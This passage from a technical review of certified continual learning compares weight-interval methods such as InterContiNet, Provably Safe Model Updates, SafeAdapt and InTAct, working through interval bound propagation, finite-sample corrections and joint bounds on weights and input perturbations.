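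HINT is nevertheless much more accurate than InterContiNet on photographs. In the task-incremental setting, it reached 90.91% on Split CIFAR-10, against InterContiNet's 72.64%, and 79.23% on Split CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks, against 42.0%. Those HINT results rely on the shortcut and on batch normalisation, which InterContiNet cannot use. The paper also gives conflicting class-incremental accuracies of 55.37% and 78.8% for Split MNIST, and of 24.19% and 72.87% for Split CIFAR-10. The lower figures are more plausible, because the higher ones are close to HINT's domain-incremental results of 79.29% and 74.01%.

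### Searching for the largest safe box

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for the box itself. They define a locally invariant domain as a connected set of weights that contains the current ones and whose points all meet a requirement, such as an average error of at most $\delta$ on the old task. Many such domains exist, including the useless one that contains only the current weights. They look for the largest because enlarging a domain cannot raise the lowest new-task loss within it.

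Finding the largest domain of any shape is intractable. They therefore mostly use boxes, and replace the true worst case with its IBP bound. With $\rho$ for the ranges, $N$ for the number of old images and $\varphi_{\text{IBP}}$ for the upper bound on the error for one image, the problem becomes

$$\max_\rho\, |\Theta(\rho)| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \varphi_{\text{IBP}}\big(\Theta(\rho),x_i,y_i\big) \le \delta ,$$

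where $|\Theta(\rho)|$ measures the size of the box.

In the two-input network, the largest box gives the first-layer weights unequal ranges. The pixels have values of 2 and 1, so the two weights on the first pixel affect the margin twice as much as the two on the second. Keeping the label correct requires $2\rho_{11}+\rho_{12}+2\rho_{21}+\rho_{22} < 1$. The volume is largest when the four terms are equal, which allows the first pixel's weights to move by almost 0.125 and the second pixel's by almost 0.25. This box has 27% more volume than the one in which every weight can move by 0.167.

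For a real network, a primal-dual search handles the constraint by giving each violation a price $\lambda$. Writing $\bar\varphi$ for the average error bound, the search alternates between

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta_1(\bar\varphi - \delta)\big), \qquad \rho \leftarrow \rho + \eta_2\,\nabla_\rho\big(|\Theta(\rho)| - \lambda\,\bar\varphi\big),$$

with step sizes $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. The price rises while the box is too large to meet the requirement and falls once it does. (The update rules printed in the paper have both signs reversed.) Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the search uses the worst-case probability of the correct class instead. A final check then computes the guaranteed accuracy of the finished box.

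In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that gave the best accuracy on the next task were smaller ones from early in the run. Later iterations seemed mainly to widen the ranges of weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that the next task needed still had almost no room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore stop early and save several boxes along the way, each with its own guarantee.

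### Projection, intersection and unseen images

Training on the next task can use any algorithm. After each step, a projection moves every weight outside its range to the nearest endpoint. If a weight's range is $[0.875,1.125]$ and a step would take it to 1.3, the projection sets it to 1.125. If there are several saved boxes, the learner can project onto the nearest one or the one with the lowest loss on the current batch.

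After each task, a new search produces a box for that task, and the learner keeps only its intersection with the earlier ones. Boxes are easy to intersect. For example, the ranges $[0.9,1.3]$ and $[1.0,1.5]$ intersect in $[1.0,1.3]$. The intersection still contains the current weights, but it can shrink and never grow as tasks arrive. If the learner has stored old images, it can avoid this restriction by computing a new box that surrounds the latest weights and satisfies all the tasks' requirements.

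A guarantee on a sample of images may fail on other images of the same task. With a single image, a huge box could pass the check and guarantee almost nothing. For an error between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the necessary correction. The requirement $\delta$ holds for the whole distribution with confidence $1-\beta$ if the average error bound on the sample is at most

$$\delta - \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{2N}} .$$

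With 1,000 images and 95% confidence, the correction is 3.9 percentage points, so guaranteeing 90% accuracy requires 93.9% on the sample. With 10,000 images, it is 1.2 points.

The inequality is valid only for images that played no part in choosing the box. The paper's main text specifies held-out data, but its pseudocode computes the box from the task's training data. Checking the finished box on held-out images would fix this. A learner that chooses among ten saved boxes should also divide $\beta$ by ten, which raises the correction for 1,000 images to 5.1 points.

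In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) avoid sampling error by applying the method to grid worlds small enough to list every relevant state. The agent learns by trial and error, and the weight box guarantees that its preferred action is safe in every critical state, meaning one where some action is unsafe. On Frozen Lake, where the agent must avoid holes in the ice, they moved the holes and retrained. The agent confined to the box remained safe in all the critical states of the original task, compared with 94% for EWC and 88% for unrestricted retraining. All three agents solved the new task. On larger grids, the confined agent did slightly worse on the new task.

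### Results on Split-MNIST and Split-CIFAR10

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared their method with EWC, LwF, InterContiNet and unprotected training. They show the accuracies only in graphs.

The Split-MNIST experiments used a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer, and averaged results over 100 runs with different pairs of digits. In the task-incremental setting, all the continual learning methods retained the old tasks. In the other two settings, accuracy declined as tasks accumulated. The proposed method remained competitive in both, and retained the first task better than the others did in the domain-incremental setting. With 15,000 stored images, a quarter of the MNIST training set, it outperformed A-GEM, a more efficient version of GEM, in the class-incremental setting.

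A safe box can leave little room to learn a new task. In a separate class-incremental test with two tasks, the basic method reached only 20% accuracy on the second pair of digits. Accuracy rose to 73% when the search used a few images from the second task to identify the weights that mattered for it and held the other 82.5% of the weights fixed, but few learners have access to future data. Using the first task's data to choose which weights to freeze gave at most 39%.

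Part of the difficulty is that a network trained on two digits confidently assigns every image to one of them, so its weights may have to move a long way before it can predict any other digit. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore add a training penalty that encourages even probabilities on images of random noise.

For Split-CIFAR10, they trained a ResNet-18 on the first task and then updated only its final linear layer. The appendix instead describes a small multilayer classifier on top of the ResNet, and it lists four hand-picked pairs of classes where the main text has five random pairs. The trends resembled those on MNIST. In the domain-incremental setting, their method was consistently more accurate than the others, although its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy those methods actually achieved. Class-incremental learning remained very hard for every method, but theirs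 retained much more of its performance on the first task.

These CIFAR-10 experiments freeze the feature layers, so the old images enter the last layer as fixed vectors. Because only this single linear layer changes, the range of each logit can be computed exactly. The results therefore do not test weight boxes in a deep network. Likewise, the language experiments in the same paper use a linear classifier on frozen text embeddings.

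### Collapsing boxes and loose bounds

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues criticise InterContiNet because it accepts any valid box, which leaves later tasks less room than necessary. They also found that its shrinking phase was unstable and that its ranges tended to collapse. The learning rates that Wołczyk and colleagues chose for the radii support this, ranging from 1,000 in one MNIST setting to $10^{-20}$ in one CIFAR-10 setting. In a timing test on two Split-MNIST tasks, InterContiNet took 51.8 seconds to compute boxes, compared with 12.9 seconds for the new method. But collapse is not inevitable, since Wołczyk and colleagues found that InterContiNet could still learn new tasks at the end of a 20-task CIFAR-100 sequence.

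Both methods use IBP, so their bounds are loose and get looser with depth. For weight boxes, this mostly restricts the early layers. Suppose the absolute weights entering each neuron add up to 3. A range that arises in the first of five layers may be $3^4 = 81$ times as wide when it reaches the logits, while a range that arises in the last layer does not grow. A search for a large box will therefore allow much wider weight ranges in the last layers than in the early ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the early layers of a deep network to be effectively frozen.

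Tighter bounds are possible with the method in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024), which extends CROWN's linear bounds to interval weights. The extension is awkward because CROWN uses the sign of each weight to decide which of two linear bounds to pass back through the network, and a weight whose range includes zero has no definite sign.

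### Protecting ranges of activations

InTAct avoids propagating intervals through the whole network. Krukowski, Helm and colleagues (2025), in *InTAct*, record the values that enter a classifier layer on each task and keep the range between the 5% and 95% quantiles for every coordinate. The smallest box that contains the ranges of all tasks so far becomes the protected region. If it has centre $m$ and radius $r$, changing the weights of output $i$ by $\Delta w_i$ and its bias by $\Delta b_i$ changes the output, anywhere in the region, by an amount between

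$$\Delta w_i\cdot m + \Delta b_i - |\Delta w_i|\cdot r \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta w_i\cdot m + \Delta b_i + |\Delta w_i|\cdot r .$$

The training loss includes a penalty equal to the squares of these two limits, averaged over the layer's $N$ outputs and multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. If this penalty is at most $\eta$, no output of the layer changes by more than $\sqrt{N\eta/\lambda}$ inside the region. Outside the region, the bound grows with the distance from it.

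The penalty controls the term $|\Delta w_i|\cdot r$, which gradient projection ignores. In this respect InTAct comes closer than the other methods to the condition for preserving robustness, which limits logit changes over a whole box. But InTAct's box describes the natural variation of old images, and an attack may push the activations outside it. The guarantee also applies to only one layer at a time, and its strength depends on how small training makes the penalty.

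InTAct can be combined with methods that freeze a large pretrained image network and train short vectors, called prompts, that adjust its output. The prompts change with every task, so old images may produce different activations than before. An additional penalty limits this drift. After the last task on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, between 96.1% and 97.0% of the old activation coordinates still lay within their ranges. Each image has 768 coordinates, so 20 to 30 fall outside for a typical image, and the simpler bound for points inside the region rarely applies to a whole image.

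Adding InTAct to KA-Prompt, the strongest earlier method, raised average accuracy on four domain-incremental benchmarks from 71.30% to 71.89%. It raised the average accuracy of three other prompt methods by 4.1 to 13.0 points. In an ablation on ImageNet-R, removing the interval penalty lowered accuracy from 74.23% to 70.75%, the largest drop from removing any one component.

### Ranges for weights and pixels together

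None of these continual learning guarantees covers perturbed images. A box that preserves accuracy on clean images may even allow weight changes that help an attacker. Suppose a pixel is black (0) in every image of an old task. The weights applied to it have no effect on those images, so the worst-case loss gives no reason to shrink their ranges. InterContiNet's ranges on MNIST start with a radius of 1, and the ranges of these weights should stay almost that wide. Later training could then increase the weights from ten such pixels to one neuron by 1 each. An attacker who brightens each of the ten pixels by 0.1 would shift that neuron's value by 1 more than before the update, even though the update didn't change its value on the clean image.

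The rule for interval weights also handles interval inputs, so propagation can start from the perturbation box of radius $\epsilon$ instead of the single image. The term $R\,r$ then contributes from the first layer on. If the resulting certified margin is positive, the network correctly labels every image in the perturbation box for every set of weights in the weight box.

For the two-input network at $\epsilon = 0.3$, the pixels lie in $[1.7,2.3]$ and $[0.7,1.3]$. When every first-layer weight can move by $p$, multiplying the ends of the ranges gives

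$$\underline z_1 = 1.7(1-p) - 1.3p = 1.7 - 3p, \qquad \overline z_2 = 2.3p + 1.3(1+p) = 1.3 + 3.6p .$$

The certified margin is $0.4 - 6.6p$, so the certificate is safe only for $p$ below 0.061, while the clean label is safe for $p$ below 0.167. The looser centre-and-radius form lowers the certificate's limit to 0.056. The true limit for robustness is 0.067, which IBP underestimates because it sets the first pixel to 1.7 when bounding one logit and to 2.3 when bounding the other.

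The weights can change less when the perturbation radius $\epsilon$ is larger. IBP allows $p$ up to $(1-2\epsilon)/(6+2\epsilon)$, while the true limit is $(1-2\epsilon)/6$.

| Perturbation radius | Limit on $p$, IBP | Limit on $p$, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 0.1 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| 0.2 | 0.094 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.061 | 0.067 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Such a joint box preserves the IBP certificate as well as robustness. The IBP bounds for any set of weights in the box lie inside the joint bounds, so rerunning IBP after an update within the box also certifies the image. Certificate retention on the covered images would be 100% after any number of tasks, without storing them. With fresh data and the finite-sample correction, the same calculation would give a lower limit on future verified accuracy.

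Researchers have bounded weights and inputs together for other purposes. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) does so for networks whose weights follow a probability distribution. It finds weight boxes that are safe for a whole region of inputs, and their total probability is a lower bound on the probability that the network is safe there. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) adds upper bounds, computed from boxes that are provably unsafe. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) uses joint propagation of inputs and weights to bound the explanations of a network's predictions, and *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) derives margin bounds for simultaneous changes to inputs and weights.

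A limited literature search found no continual-learning experiment that bounds weights and inputs together. To cover both, the search for the largest safe box would only need to start each propagation from an input perturbation box and require a minimum verified accuracy. The network would need IBP training first, so that it has a certified margin that weight updates can use up. Leaving enough room for new tasks would be harder, because safe boxes for clean accuracy alone already restrict learning severely on Split-MNIST, and adding a perturbation radius can only make them smaller.
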